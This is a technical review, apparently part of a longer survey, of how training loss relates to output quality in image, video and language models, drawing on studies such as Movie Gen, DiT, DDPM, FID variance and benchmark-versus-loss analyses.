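Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) reports human ratings of a single 30-billion-parameter flow model for video at different points in its training. The developers saved copies every few thousand steps during the 768-pixel stage, and raters compared videos from a later copy with videos from an earlier one. The table gives the later copy's net win rate, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. "Motion completeness" is the amount of movement, whether or not it looks right.

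| Steps, later and earlier copy | Overall quality | Frame consistency | Motion completeness | Motion naturalness | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,600 and 10,200 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 19,200 and 15,600 | 13.7 | −0.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 37,000 and 26,400 | 0.4 | −4.3 | 0.8 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| 59,000 and 54,000 | 6.3 | −1.3 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 8.0 |

Validation loss fell smoothly over this stage, and the developers conclude that it correlates well with human judgment, especially for overall quality and the match to the prompt. Every number in those two columns is positive, but some are small. When the developers compared Movie Gen with rival systems, they estimated the standard deviation of a net win rate at about 5 points for overall quality, and counted a win as significant only beyond two standard deviations. By that threshold, the later copy clearly won on overall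 quality in the first two pairs, won moderately in the last, and tied in the third, even though the copies in the third pair were 10,600 steps apart. Frame consistency improved clearly in the first pair and then drifted slightly down.

The table doesn't include the losses, so it can't show whether the tie came from a period when loss had barely changed. The developers also lowered the learning rate whenever the loss stopped falling, so training time, learning rate and loss all changed together, and the ratings can't separate their effects. The evidence supports only the claim that, within one run, a lower loss usually goes with videos that people like at least as well.

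The same developers found that neither FVD nor the Inception Score, another automatic measure, correlated with human ratings of video quality. Their validation loss was therefore a better guide to quality than these standard measures. Besnier and colleagues' table of driving videos relies partly on FVD, so this finding also weakens the table as evidence about quality, and its one reversal may have been due to a fault in the measure.

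### Compute, loss and FID in diffusion transformers

Two years earlier, in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) had used a transformer instead of the convolutional network that was usual in diffusion models at the time, and studied how image quality improved with compute. Esser and colleagues built on their design, known as DiT.

Peebles and Xie trained 12 models on ImageNet, one for each combination of four model sizes and three patch sizes. They trained each model for 400,000 steps with the same settings, which they did not tune for any size. A DiT cuts the compressed picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Halving the side of a patch gives four times as many tokens and at least four times the compute, with almost the same number of parameters. The table shows each model's FID, with the compute for one pass through the network in parentheses,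 in billions of operations.

| Parameters | Patch side 8 | Patch side 4 | Patch side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 153.6 (0.4) | 100.4 (1.4) | 68.4 (6.1) |
| 130 million | 122.7 (1.4) | 68.4 (5.6) | 43.5 (23.0) |
| 458 million | 118.9 (5.0) | 45.6 (19.7) | 23.3 (80.7) |
| 675 million | 106.4 (7.4) | 43.0 (29.1) | 19.5 (118.6) |

FID improved each time the model was made larger or the patches smaller. Models that used more compute also had lower training loss. Peebles and Xie plot FID and loss against compute or training time but never against each other, so their study connects loss with quality only indirectly.

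Compute alone doesn't determine quality, even among models that share a design. The paper reports that models with similar compute per pass reach similar FID, and two models in its table both score 68.4. But the 458-million-parameter model with the largest patches uses nearly as much compute as those two and has a much worse FID of 118.9.

Compute predicts image quality even less reliably when the design changes. Peebles and Xie tried four ways of feeding the class label and noise level into their largest network. FID ranged from 19.5 to 35.2, although three of the four versions used almost the same compute. The version that used the most compute came third. They compared the versions by FID, not loss, so we can't tell from this experiment whether loss would have ranked them correctly.

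Esser and colleagues trained four architectures on the same captioned pictures and tracked validation loss, FID, and the CLIP score, which uses a separate network to rate how well a picture matches its caption. Their new architecture did well on all three. This is some evidence that loss can be used to compare architectures, provided the objective and the data stay the same.

### When the training formula changes

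Before the scaling study, Esser and colleagues tested 61 training formulas that differ in how they mix image and noise, what the network predicts and how often each noise level comes up. They did not rely on loss to choose among them. They warn that the losses of different formulas aren't comparable and don't necessarily correlate with sample quality.

They trained every formula on two datasets, with the same architecture and optimizer. Within each run, they used validation loss to pick the best point in training. To compare formulas, they generated images and ranked the formulas by CLIP score and FID together, across 24 combinations of dataset, sampling settings and ways of averaging the network's weights.

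The two quality measures, CLIP score and FID, often disagreed. On one dataset, the formula with the best CLIP score (0.234) had a worse FID (147.7) than the formula the team adopted, which had a CLIP score of 0.224 and an FID of 89.9. The rankings also depended on the number of sampling steps. The formula that ranked first with 50 steps had an average rank of 8.5 with 5 steps. A single loss could not have predicted all of these rankings, even if the losses had been comparable.

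Meta's developers had the same problem with video. They compared flow training with an older diffusion formula on a 5-billion-parameter version of their model, keeping everything else constant. The raw losses from the two methods can't be compared, but raters preferred the flow model by a net 16.5 points for overall quality, slightly more than the largest gain between two copies in the checkpoint comparison.

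Even within one family of models, lower loss does not always come with better images. Fan and colleagues trained four kinds of autoregressive image model, and the loss of each kind fell as a power law in model size up to 3 billion parameters. But the models that predicted discrete tokens in a fixed order stopped improving on both FID and GenEval at around 1 billion parameters.

### Better pictures at the same loss

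Some developers now prefer loss to FID when they compare pretrained models. *Chimera* (2026), a scaling study of image diffusion models, argues that under a fixed objective the diffusion loss is the more faithful measure, because it doesn't depend on the sampling method, guidance or later training. That is a good reason to compare pretraining runs by loss. But the pictures users see depend on all three, and each can change quality a great deal.

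Guidance is the clearest case of output improving with no change in loss, because it leaves the trained network as it is. During sampling, the system makes one prediction with the class label or prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. When Peebles and Xie applied guidance to their largest model after its full training, FID improved from 9.62 to 2.27. The images became less varied, though, as recall, an estimate of how much of the range of real pictures the model covers, fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

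Later training can matter about as much. Meta's developers fine-tuned their video model on a small set of carefully chosen videos, and raters preferred the result to the pretrained model by a net 34.7 points, about twice the largest gain between two pretraining copies. After Esser and colleagues trained their largest image model further on human preferences, its GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Its score for colours rose from 0.74 to 0.83, but its score for position fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

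Training data also affect quality. Esser and colleagues trained two small models for 250,000 steps, one on original web captions and one on an even mix of those and machine-written captions. The mix raised the GenEval score from 43% to 50%, about as much as they gained by growing a model from 2 to 8 billion parameters. They held the captions fixed in the scaling study, so its loss-to-quality curve can't predict this kind of improvement.

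In standard training, an image model predicts each part of a picture from correct earlier parts, so the loss doesn't measure how well the model handles its own mistakes, which it has to build on when it generates a picture. *Infinity* describes a training method that flips some bits at random and teaches the model to compensate. This improved FID from 9.76 to 3.48, while flipping bits without the correction left it at 9.69. Language models normally train on correct earlier tokens too, so this gap between loss and quality can't by itself explain why text would be the less predictable medium.

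## Image models whose loss and sample quality disagree

In the Stable Diffusion 3 study, models from one family made better pictures as their loss fell. When other researchers changed the training objective or the way pictures were encoded, the model with the lower loss made clearly worse pictures in several comparisons.

Much of this evidence concerns *likelihood*, the probability a model gives to real pictures it has not seen. Researchers report its negative logarithm in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. This is cross-entropy for pictures, so lower is better, and a uniform guess among the 256 possible colour values gives 8 bits. For a diffusion model, researchers usually calculate an upper bound on this number, which is a sum of the denoising errors at all noise levels, weighted in one particular way.

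### A good likelihood with bad pictures

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, argued that likelihood and the look of a model's samples are "largely independent" when each example has many dimensions, as a picture does. One of their examples, which they take from van den Oord and Dambre, mixes a good model $p$ with a bad model $q$ that generates white noise:

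$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

To generate a picture, the mixture uses $q$ 99 times out of 100, so nearly all of its pictures are noise. But the probability it gives to a real picture is at least a hundredth of what $p$ gives, because $q$ can only add to the total. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln m(x) \le -\ln p(x) + \ln 100$$

The loss therefore rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats per picture. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 32×32 pixels and 3,072 colour values, so the increase is at most 0.0022 bits per dimension, which would barely show in results rounded to two decimals. Theis and colleagues note that the losses of different models on these pictures can differ by thousands of nats.

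A model can also have excellent samples and a terrible likelihood. For example, a model that stores its training pictures and outputs one at random, with noise too faint to see, produces pictures that look perfect but gives almost no probability to any picture it hasn't stored. If this model replaces the white noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats worse than that of $p$ alone.

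The noisy mixture would still be useful for some tasks, such as labeling a real picture or filling in a missing part. The visible pixels are far more probable under $p$ than under $q$, so conditioning on them shifts nearly all the weight to $p$. Likewise, on a 1,000-token document, a text mixture that is 99% gibberish would have a loss at most 0.0046 nats per token higher than that of its good component alone, but a sensible prompt would usually be enough to shift the weight to the good component.

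This argument shows only that such a mixture is possible, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The argument also depends on how far the model's loss is above the irreducible loss. Making a perfect model output noise a fraction $f$ of the time raises its loss by about $-\ln(1-f)$, which is 0.69 nats when half the pictures are noise and 0.11 nats when a tenth are. Likelihood alone can therefore guarantee good pictures only when the reducible loss is a fraction of a nat per picture. In Henighan and colleagues' fit, the reducible loss for a 16×16 picture is still 21 nats at 100 petaflop-days.

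Theis and colleagues cited some contrary evidence in 2015. Gerhard and colleagues (2013) had found that models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling people with small image patches. But all of those models were trained to maximize likelihood. Theis and colleagues suspected that the correlation might disappear among models with different training objectives, and researchers could later check this with diffusion models.

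### Weights on the noise levels

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with two sets of weights. The first set comes from the likelihood bound. For one of the two variance settings they tried, the weight on the squared error at step $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{\beta_t}{2\,(1-\beta_t)\,\sigma_t^2}$$

$\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of all the noise added by step $t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised $\beta_t$ steadily from 0.0001 to 0.02. The total noise is tiny in the first steps, so dividing by it makes their weights large. The formula gives a weight of about 0.27 at step 2, 0.07 at step 10 and 0.006 at step 500, so an error at step 2 counts about 50 times as much as an equal error at step 500.

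The second set of weights is simpler because it counts every step equally. Compared with the bound, it puts less weight on removing the faintest noise, which sets exact colour values that people can hardly see, and more on removing heavier noise, which determines what is in the picture.

With the weights from the bound, the network reached 3.70 bits per dimension and an FID of 13.51. With equal weights, it had a slightly worse 3.75 bits per dimension but a much better FID of 3.17. The loss in likelihood was about 106 nats per image, 23 times the maximum loss for the noisy mixture. Ho and colleagues found that their models used most of their bits to describe details too fine to see, so a model can gain or lose many nats without any visible change.

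Nichol and Dhariwal repeated the comparison in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), using an improved noise schedule. For two of the three objectives, the network also learned how much noise to add back at each generation step. They trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Their "hybrid" objective adds the likelihood bound, multiplied by 0.001, to the equal-weights loss.

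| Data | Objective | Training steps | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Equal weights | 200,000 | 3.68 | 27.0 |
| ImageNet | Hybrid | 200,000 | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| ImageNet | Likelihood bound | 200,000 | 3.57 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet | Hybrid | 1.5 million | 3.57 | 19.2 |
| ImageNet | Likelihood bound | 1.5 million | 3.53 | 40.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Equal weights | 500,000 | 3.26 | 3.05 |
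| CIFAR-10 | Hybrid | 500,000 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood bound | 500,000 | 2.94 | 11.47 |

At equal training length, each gain in likelihood comes with a worse FID. Two of the ImageNet models have the same likelihood of 3.57 bits, but one has an FID of 56.7 and the other 19.2. Longer training improves both numbers under either objective. The table has too few points to show the shape of a curve, only two per objective, but it is consistent with each objective having its own loss-to-quality curve, with the curves far apart. Of the three claims about predictability, these results are consistent with (b) but not with (c).

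Nichol and Dhariwal also tested how FID and likelihood scale with compute by training networks of four widths on ImageNet with the hybrid objective. FID approximately followed a power law, and likelihood followed one less closely. This reverses the usual expectation that loss scales regularly and quality erratically. They suggest that likelihood may fit less well because the irreducible loss is unexpectedly high for this type of model, or because the networks had begun to overfit. They also note that the hybrid objective doesn't directly optimize for the best likelihood. They call the result preliminary, and each trend line depends on a constant that they had to approximate.

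The largest gap between loss and sample quality is in a table of published results that Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) compiled in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*. The table lists a diffusion model called W-PCDM twice, trained equally long on CIFAR-10 but with different weights. With weights from VDM, a model known for its likelihoods, it reached 2.35 bits per dimension and an FID of 6.23. With weights from another design, EDM, it had a better FID of 2.42 but a likelihood of 10.31 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8 bits of a uniform guess over pixel values.

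Shen and colleagues list both likelihood and FID on CIFAR-10 for 12 entries in this table. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.65, so entries with better likelihoods tended to have worse FID. This is partly because teams that want a record likelihood choose weights that favour it. The table shows that likelihood and FID compete in practice, but it can't isolate the effect of the weights because the entries also differ in architecture and training length.

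### The latent space

Most large image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, produce *latents*, the compressed grids that an autoencoder uses to represent images, and a decoder turns them into pictures. Developers measure the denoising loss on these latents, so what a loss value means depends on the autoencoder.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether that loss can be compared across autoencoders in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*. They took 13 published autoencoders, some trained only to reconstruct pictures and others with additional goals. For almost every one, they trained a small and a large diffusion model for 40 passes through ImageNet. They correlated several measures with the FID of the generated pictures, with and without guidance.

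| Measure | Range of correlations with the FID of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Diffusion loss | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| FID of reconstructed pictures | −0.31 to −0.04 |
| Pixel error of reconstructed pictures | −0.85 to −0.78 |
| Interpolated FID | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Lower is better for every measure, so a useful predictor has a correlation near 1. None of the correlations for diffusion loss is statistically significant, but 13 autoencoders are a small sample. An observed correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75, so the loss may predict quality better than the table suggests. The results for pixel error are clearer. Surprisingly, autoencoders that reproduced pictures more exactly led to worse generated pictures.

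Xu, He and colleagues propose a measure called interpolated FID. For each picture in a set, they find the one with the most similar latent and decode the point halfway between the two latents. They then compute the FID between all the decoded results and the real pictures. Researchers can calculate interpolated FID from an autoencoder before training a diffusion model.

Their explanation starts from evidence that diffusion models make new pictures partly by interpolating between training examples. If the points halfway between encoded examples decode into realistic pictures, new samples probably will too. Training an autoencoder only for reconstruction favors placing the encodings of different pictures far apart, because that makes them easier for the decoder to distinguish. The space between them may then decode into nonsense, and a diffusion model that generates a point there will produce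 a bad picture even if its average error is small.

The correlation may be high partly because interpolated FID and the FID it predicts share the same flaws. Those flaws can't be the whole reason, since the FID of reconstructed images shares them but hardly correlates with generation quality. The test covers only one dataset and one type of diffusion model.

Changing the encoding changed what the loss measures, as it did with Li and colleagues' image tokenizers. One autoencoder in the comparison encodes each picture as 4,096 numbers, and another uses 196,608. There is little reason to expect the same average error in both to mean the same picture quality.

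### An unknown floor

Each latent space also has its own minimum loss. For clean-image prediction, Xu, Luo and colleagues give it as

$$J_t^{*} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_0 \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\, \big\rVert^2$$

This is the uncertainty about the clean picture $x_0$ that remains after seeing the noisy picture $x_t$. It depends on the data and how noise is added, but not on the network.

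Comparing losses across latent spaces can mislead when their minimum losses differ. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.32 in a latent space where the minimum is 0.30, and another has a loss of 0.20 where the minimum is 0.10. The second model has the lower loss, but it is 0.10 above its minimum, while the first is only 0.02 above its own.

To estimate the minimum loss, Xu, Luo and colleagues added noise to training pictures and worked out which clean pictures could have produced each noisy one. Comparing every noisy picture with the whole dataset would be exact but takes too long for large datasets, so they used random subsets and corrected for the resulting bias. They applied the method to models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on ImageNet at 64×64 and 512×512 pixels. The training loss followed a power law more closely after they subtracted the estimated minimum. Some of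 the irregularity in earlier scaling plots may therefore come from plotting the loss without subtracting its minimum.

Xu, Luo and colleagues also used the size of the excess loss at each noise level to design a new training schedule. The schedule improved FID by 2% and 14% for two diffusion designs on CIFAR-10, and by 7% and 25% on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. It improved FID by 9% for a third model, trained at 256×256 pixels. This is evidence that the excess loss contains information about quality that is hidden in the raw loss.

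But an excess of zero would not be ideal, because a network that reached the minimum would reproduce its training pictures, like the lookup table in Theis and colleagues' argument. The estimate treats the training set as if it contained every possible picture. For a finite set, the perfect denoiser averages the stored pictures, giving most weight to those nearest the noisy input, and as the noise disappears it settles on one of them. Xu, Luo and colleagues therefore use the minimum as a reference point and warn that trying to reach it may cause overfitting. When the training loss is already close to the minimum, a further drop can mean more copying instead of better pictures.

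### Averaged networks and larger training sets

Combining several trained networks can lower the loss without changing the data, the weights or the encoding. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* tests this on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ, a set of face images. The researchers trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions at every step of generation.

With a squared error, averaging is certain to help the loss. If $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the networks' predictions, $\bar s$ is their mean and $s$ is the target, then

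$$\lVert \bar s - s \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert s_k - s \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert s_k - \bar s \rVert^2$$

The error of the networks' mean prediction equals their average error minus the amount by which their predictions differ, so averaging should reduce the error. In the experiments, the loss fell consistently and likelihood generally improved, but FID did not improve reliably with the mean, the median or several other ways of combining predictions. In one example with faces, the combined model had a better FID than its average member but a worse one than its best member.

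This result is limited evidence because the reduction in loss was small, and any resulting gain in FID might have been too small to detect. The paper cites earlier work showing that diffusion networks with different starting points learn nearly the same function, which leaves little disagreement for averaging to remove. Still, the result shows that a reliable improvement in loss need not noticeably improve the pictures.

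Networks disagree far more when they are trained on different pictures. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* uses this disagreement to predict quality. Its central quantity, *model information*, measures how much one generated picture reveals about which model, and therefore which training set, produced it. Model information is zero if models trained on different samples of photographs generate indistinguishable pictures, but if each model copies its own training set, a single picture is enough to identify the model.

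The researchers calculate model information from the differences between the models' predictions, added up over noise levels. The denoising error consists of an irreducible part, a *bias* that all the models share, and a *variance*, which is the scatter of individual models around their average. Model information captures only the variance.

For the main experiment, they trained ImageNet models of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on training sets of 10 to 100,000 pictures. They trained four models for each combination, each on its own random sample of pictures. Models trained on few pictures memorized them. Around a critical number of pictures, which was higher for larger models, the models gradually stopped copying and began to produce new but blurred pictures. Beyond that point, the pictures became more realistic and model information fell towards a constant, with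 its excess over that constant shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of training pictures.

Model information correlated strongly with memorization for small training sets and with FID for large ones. The researchers also report that their fitted law accurately predicted FID for model and training-set sizes outside the range of the fit. In these experiments, image quality was therefore predictable from one component of the error rather than from the total. Such a prediction also requires knowing which side of the critical size a model is on, because model information tracks realism on only one side. The experiments cover small models of a single design, so they don't show that one law would fit several model families.

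### Loss and human judgements of naturalness

All the comparisons so far use automatic scores to judge pictures. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) instead compares the losses of 25 open models, 16 for images and 9 for video, with people's ratings of how natural pictures look. The pictures were photographs of faces and computer-rendered scenes, not the models' own output, so the experiment tests whether a model has a higher loss on pictures that people find unnatural.

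The loss on a single picture was a poor guide to its quality because it depends heavily on how complicated the picture is. Removing a shadow can lower the loss, since there is less detail to predict, even though the scene now looks wrong. On a standard set of distorted photographs, the loss also did not track people's ratings across types of distortion.

Fukiage therefore compared each picture with an altered version of itself. In 140 faces, he flipped the eyes and mouth vertically, then showed the faces both upright and upside down. People find the altered face grotesque when it is upright but barely notice the change when it is upside down. In 288 pairs of rendered scenes, the altered version had a mismatched shadow, reflection or direction of light. For each pair, he subtracted the loss on the original from the loss on the altered picture and compared the result with the drop in people's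 ratings.

These differences correlated much more strongly with the ratings. The highest correlation for any model was 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. Like people, the models reacted strongly to altered upright faces and weakly to altered inverted ones. There were exceptions. For example, people noticed small mismatches in the colour of a reflection, but the models' response to them decreased.

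Subtracting the loss on the original removes the part that depends on what the picture contains. Similarly, differences in loss are easier to interpret within one model family, where all the models share the same irreducible loss and encoding. Noise level also mattered here, because the loss matched people's judgments best at an earlier point in the denoising schedule than the point where it changed most in response to the alterations. A loss averaged over the whole schedule combines the two.

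### How much of the disagreement comes from FID

FID varies by chance as well as with quality. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured the chance variation by training several hundred image models on ImageNet. In their main experiment, they trained the same network 25 times, changing only the random choices, and scored ten sets of pictures from each model. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

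Most of the variation in FID came from training. The standard deviation was 0.44 between models and 0.14 between sets of pictures from one model, so repeated sampling, the usual check, misses the larger source of error. The random noise added to pictures during training contributed most to the variation between models, followed by the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Larger models and longer training didn't make the scores much more consistent, and the standard deviation stayed at about 1% to 2% of FID.

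Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. This threshold is lenient. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.3%, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time. This variation could greatly affect scaling studies, because a lucky run sometimes used half the compute of an unlucky one to reach the same FID. A curve with one run per model size could easily show a bend that is due to chance.

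Random variation of this size could explain the smaller disagreements. It might hide any benefit from averaging networks, and it makes the 2% improvement from Xu, Luo and colleagues' schedule hard to trust. It could also explain part of the gap between 27.0 and 28.0 in Nichol and Dhariwal's table. But it can't explain the doubling of FID when they trained on the likelihood bound, or the fourfold improvement in FID when Ho and colleagues changed the weights.

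FID also has systematic faults that more runs would not remove. Dufour and colleagues review work showing that differences in how software resizes or compresses pictures can change FID by as much as a claimed record improvement. Matching the balance of ImageNet's categories lowers FID without making the pictures look better. FID also tends to underrate diffusion models, but this matters less when both models in a comparison use diffusion, as they did for Ho and colleagues and for Nichol and Dhariwal.

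Equal weights also improved Ho and colleagues' other quality measure, the Inception Score, from 7.67 to 9.46 (higher is better). But this score relies on an Inception classifier, as FID does, so it is not an independent check. Their comparison includes no human ratings, so we can't tell how much of the fourfold FID difference would be visible to people.

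## Forty-six text benchmarks plotted against loss

Most of the image studies compare loss with a few summary scores, while language-model researchers have plotted dozens of separate benchmarks against it. The team that trained one set of language models could predict their average benchmark performance from loss very accurately. A later team looked at the same models and benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and found that fewer than half improve predictably. Both findings can be true, because an average can be predictable even when most of the benchmarks in it are not.

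### Predicting an average

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained each model on one of three text datasets: C4 (English web pages), RefinedWeb (also web pages) or RedPajama (a mix including web pages, books and code). All the models used the same tokenizer and similar architectures, so the models trained on each dataset form roughly one family.

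They also varied the number of training tokens per parameter, $M$, from 5 to 640. About 20 is close to optimal for a given compute budget, but developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run.

The forecast has two steps. The first predicts loss from compute $C$ and $M$:

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, and $a$, $b$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants. The term with $a$ is the cost of having too few parameters, and the term with $b$ is the cost of having too little data. The second step predicts the average error on benchmarks from loss:

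$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

$\mathrm{Err}$ is the share of wrong answers, averaged over tasks with equal weight. The constant $\epsilon$ is the error that a very bad model approaches, while $k$ and $\gamma$ set how fast the error falls as loss decreases. Since $e^{L}$ is the perplexity, the error is also a power law in perplexity.

For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted values are $\epsilon = 0.857$, $k = 2.21$ and $\gamma = 0.715$. The formula gives an average error of 60% at a loss of 3.0 nats, 49% at 2.5 and 33% at 2.0, so each half-nat drop in loss reduces the error by more than the previous one. At the fitted irreducible loss of 1.84 nats, the error would still be about 26%.

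Gadre and colleagues fitted the error formula to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the average error of two models that each took at least 20 times as much compute as those six together. The average covered 17 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had scored 10 points above chance. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

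The same method was much less accurate on single tasks. The table gives its forecast errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, again as percentages of the true value. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast error of 80% would mean the method had predicted either 54% or 6%.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | 17-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
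| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA ask science questions, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks which ending fits a short description.

The figure of 0.05% is probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the forecast error for the RedPajama average rose to 10.64%, and the one for RefinedWeb rose from 2.94% to 15.79%. With three constants fitted to only five or six models, one unusual point can change the forecast a lot. For single tasks, dropping that model sometimes reduced the error, as with HellaSwag for RefinedWeb, where it fell from 82% to 6.5%. Some of the large errors in the table may therefore come from a fragile fit rather than an irregular benchmark.

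### The tasks one at a time

Gadre and colleagues published their models' results on 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's score against loss. They called a task predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in the formula above. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this definition.

The other 28 tasks fell into the team's five irregular types. As loss decreased, their scores got worse (inverse), changed direction (nonmonotonic), improved with a lot of scatter (noisy), showed no pattern (trendless), or stayed low and then climbed steeply (breakthrough).

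This is consistent with the earlier study. Gadre and colleagues had already noted that scores on ARC-Easy follow their curve, while scores on a BIG-bench task about computer-science algorithms improve suddenly and those on the mathematics test MathQA stay near chance. They left forecasts for single tasks to future work.

The 39% is a count for these tasks and these models, and several details affect how far it generalises:

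- Most of the models are small. Many of the tasks, including law-school admission questions, are too hard for them, and a benchmark on which every model guesses will look trendless. The same benchmark might follow a clear curve among larger models.
- Some tasks have very few questions. Two of them have 32 questions each, so a single answer changes the score by 3 points. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions.
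- A breakthrough task can still depend closely on loss. Lourie and colleagues describe these tasks with an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part but may fit well once the whole curve is visible.
- The list counts some benchmarks twice. HellaSwag and MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, each appear once with worked examples in the prompt and once without, or with different numbers of examples.
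- At least one task may have had wrong answers. An early version of the testing software contained incorrect labels for SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and Gadre and colleagues used that version for at least some experiments. Lourie and colleagues say they left SIQA out of their analysis for this reason, though their total of 46 appears to include it.

The sorting also seems to be based on how each plot looks, since the paper gives no numerical cut-off between, say, noisy and predictable tasks. Another team might sort several tasks differently, but predictable tasks would be a majority only if it reclassified at least six of the 28 irregular tasks as predictable.

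### How irregular tasks make a smooth average

An invented example with five tasks shows how the two results fit together. Each column gives the percentage of correct answers for a model whose loss is shown at the top.

| Task | 3.4 nats | 3.2 nats | 3.0 nats | 2.8 nats | 2.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 |
| Breakthrough | 2 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 44 |
| Inverse | 48 | 46 | 44 | 41 | 38 |
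| Nonmonotonic | 32 | 53 | 55 | 52 | 44 |
| Noisy | 38 | 33 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| **Average** | **30** | **34** | **38** | **42** | **46** |

The average rises by exactly 4 points at every step, although only one task follows a similar pattern. Someone who saw the first three columns could correctly predict the average in the last column, but would probably predict about 5% on the breakthrough task, where the model scores 44%.

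These numbers cancel exactly by design, but averaging real scores also smooths them, for two reasons. First, random errors partly cancel. If each score has an independent random error of 5 points, the average of 17 tasks has an error of about 1.2 points, and the average of 46 tasks about 0.7. Second, sudden improvements blend together when they happen at different losses. If 20 tasks each jumped from 0 to 100% at a different loss, the average would rise in steps of only 5 points.

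Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all the tasks at once, and it works less well when scores on many tasks jump at about the same loss. It also doesn't help a forecaster who wants to predict one ability, such as writing a computer virus or solving a particular kind of mathematics problem, because the average may be close to its forecast while that ability is far from its own.

The real data behave much like the example. The 17-task average was predictable even though it includes the algorithms task, with its sudden step, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that Lourie and colleagues classify as nonmonotonic. The average of all 46 tasks was also predictable, with Gadre and colleagues reporting a forecast error below 3%. The error stayed below about 10% when they removed up to 40 tasks, starting with those on which small models scored closest to chance, but it rose sharply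 when they removed more.

Image studies benefit from the same smoothing, as the GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion 3 showed. No study has sorted dozens of separate image skills the way Lourie and colleagues sorted text tasks, so there is no image figure to compare with the 39%.

### The text used to measure loss

To compare models trained on different text collections, researchers have to measure their losses on the same held-out text, because some text is harder to predict. But there is no agreement on which text to use, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice can reverse a comparison.

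They used CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama had better CoQA scores than models trained on C4 at the same loss. When they measured loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models had the better scores at the same loss. Switching the loss dataset changed only the horizontal positions of the points, since each model's CoQA score stayed the same.

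The likely reason is that the RedPajama mixture includes code, while C4 contains very little. Invented numbers for two small and two large models show how the reversal works:

| Training text and size | Loss on web text | Loss on code | CoQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, small | 3.2 | 2.8 | 20% |
| C4, large | 2.8 | 2.4 | 35% |
| RedPajama, small | 3.2 | 2.4 | 25% |
| RedPajama, large | 2.8 | 2.0 | 40% |

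At a web loss of 3.2, the RedPajama model scores 25% and the C4 model scores 20%. At a code loss of 2.4, the C4 model scores 35% and the RedPajama model scores 25%, but the C4 model in this comparison is large and the RedPajama model is small. Training on code gave the small model a low code loss without making it as good as the large one at answering questions.

HellaSwag showed the same effect, but more mildly. The two groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code, they followed different curves, and the C4 models appeared much better.

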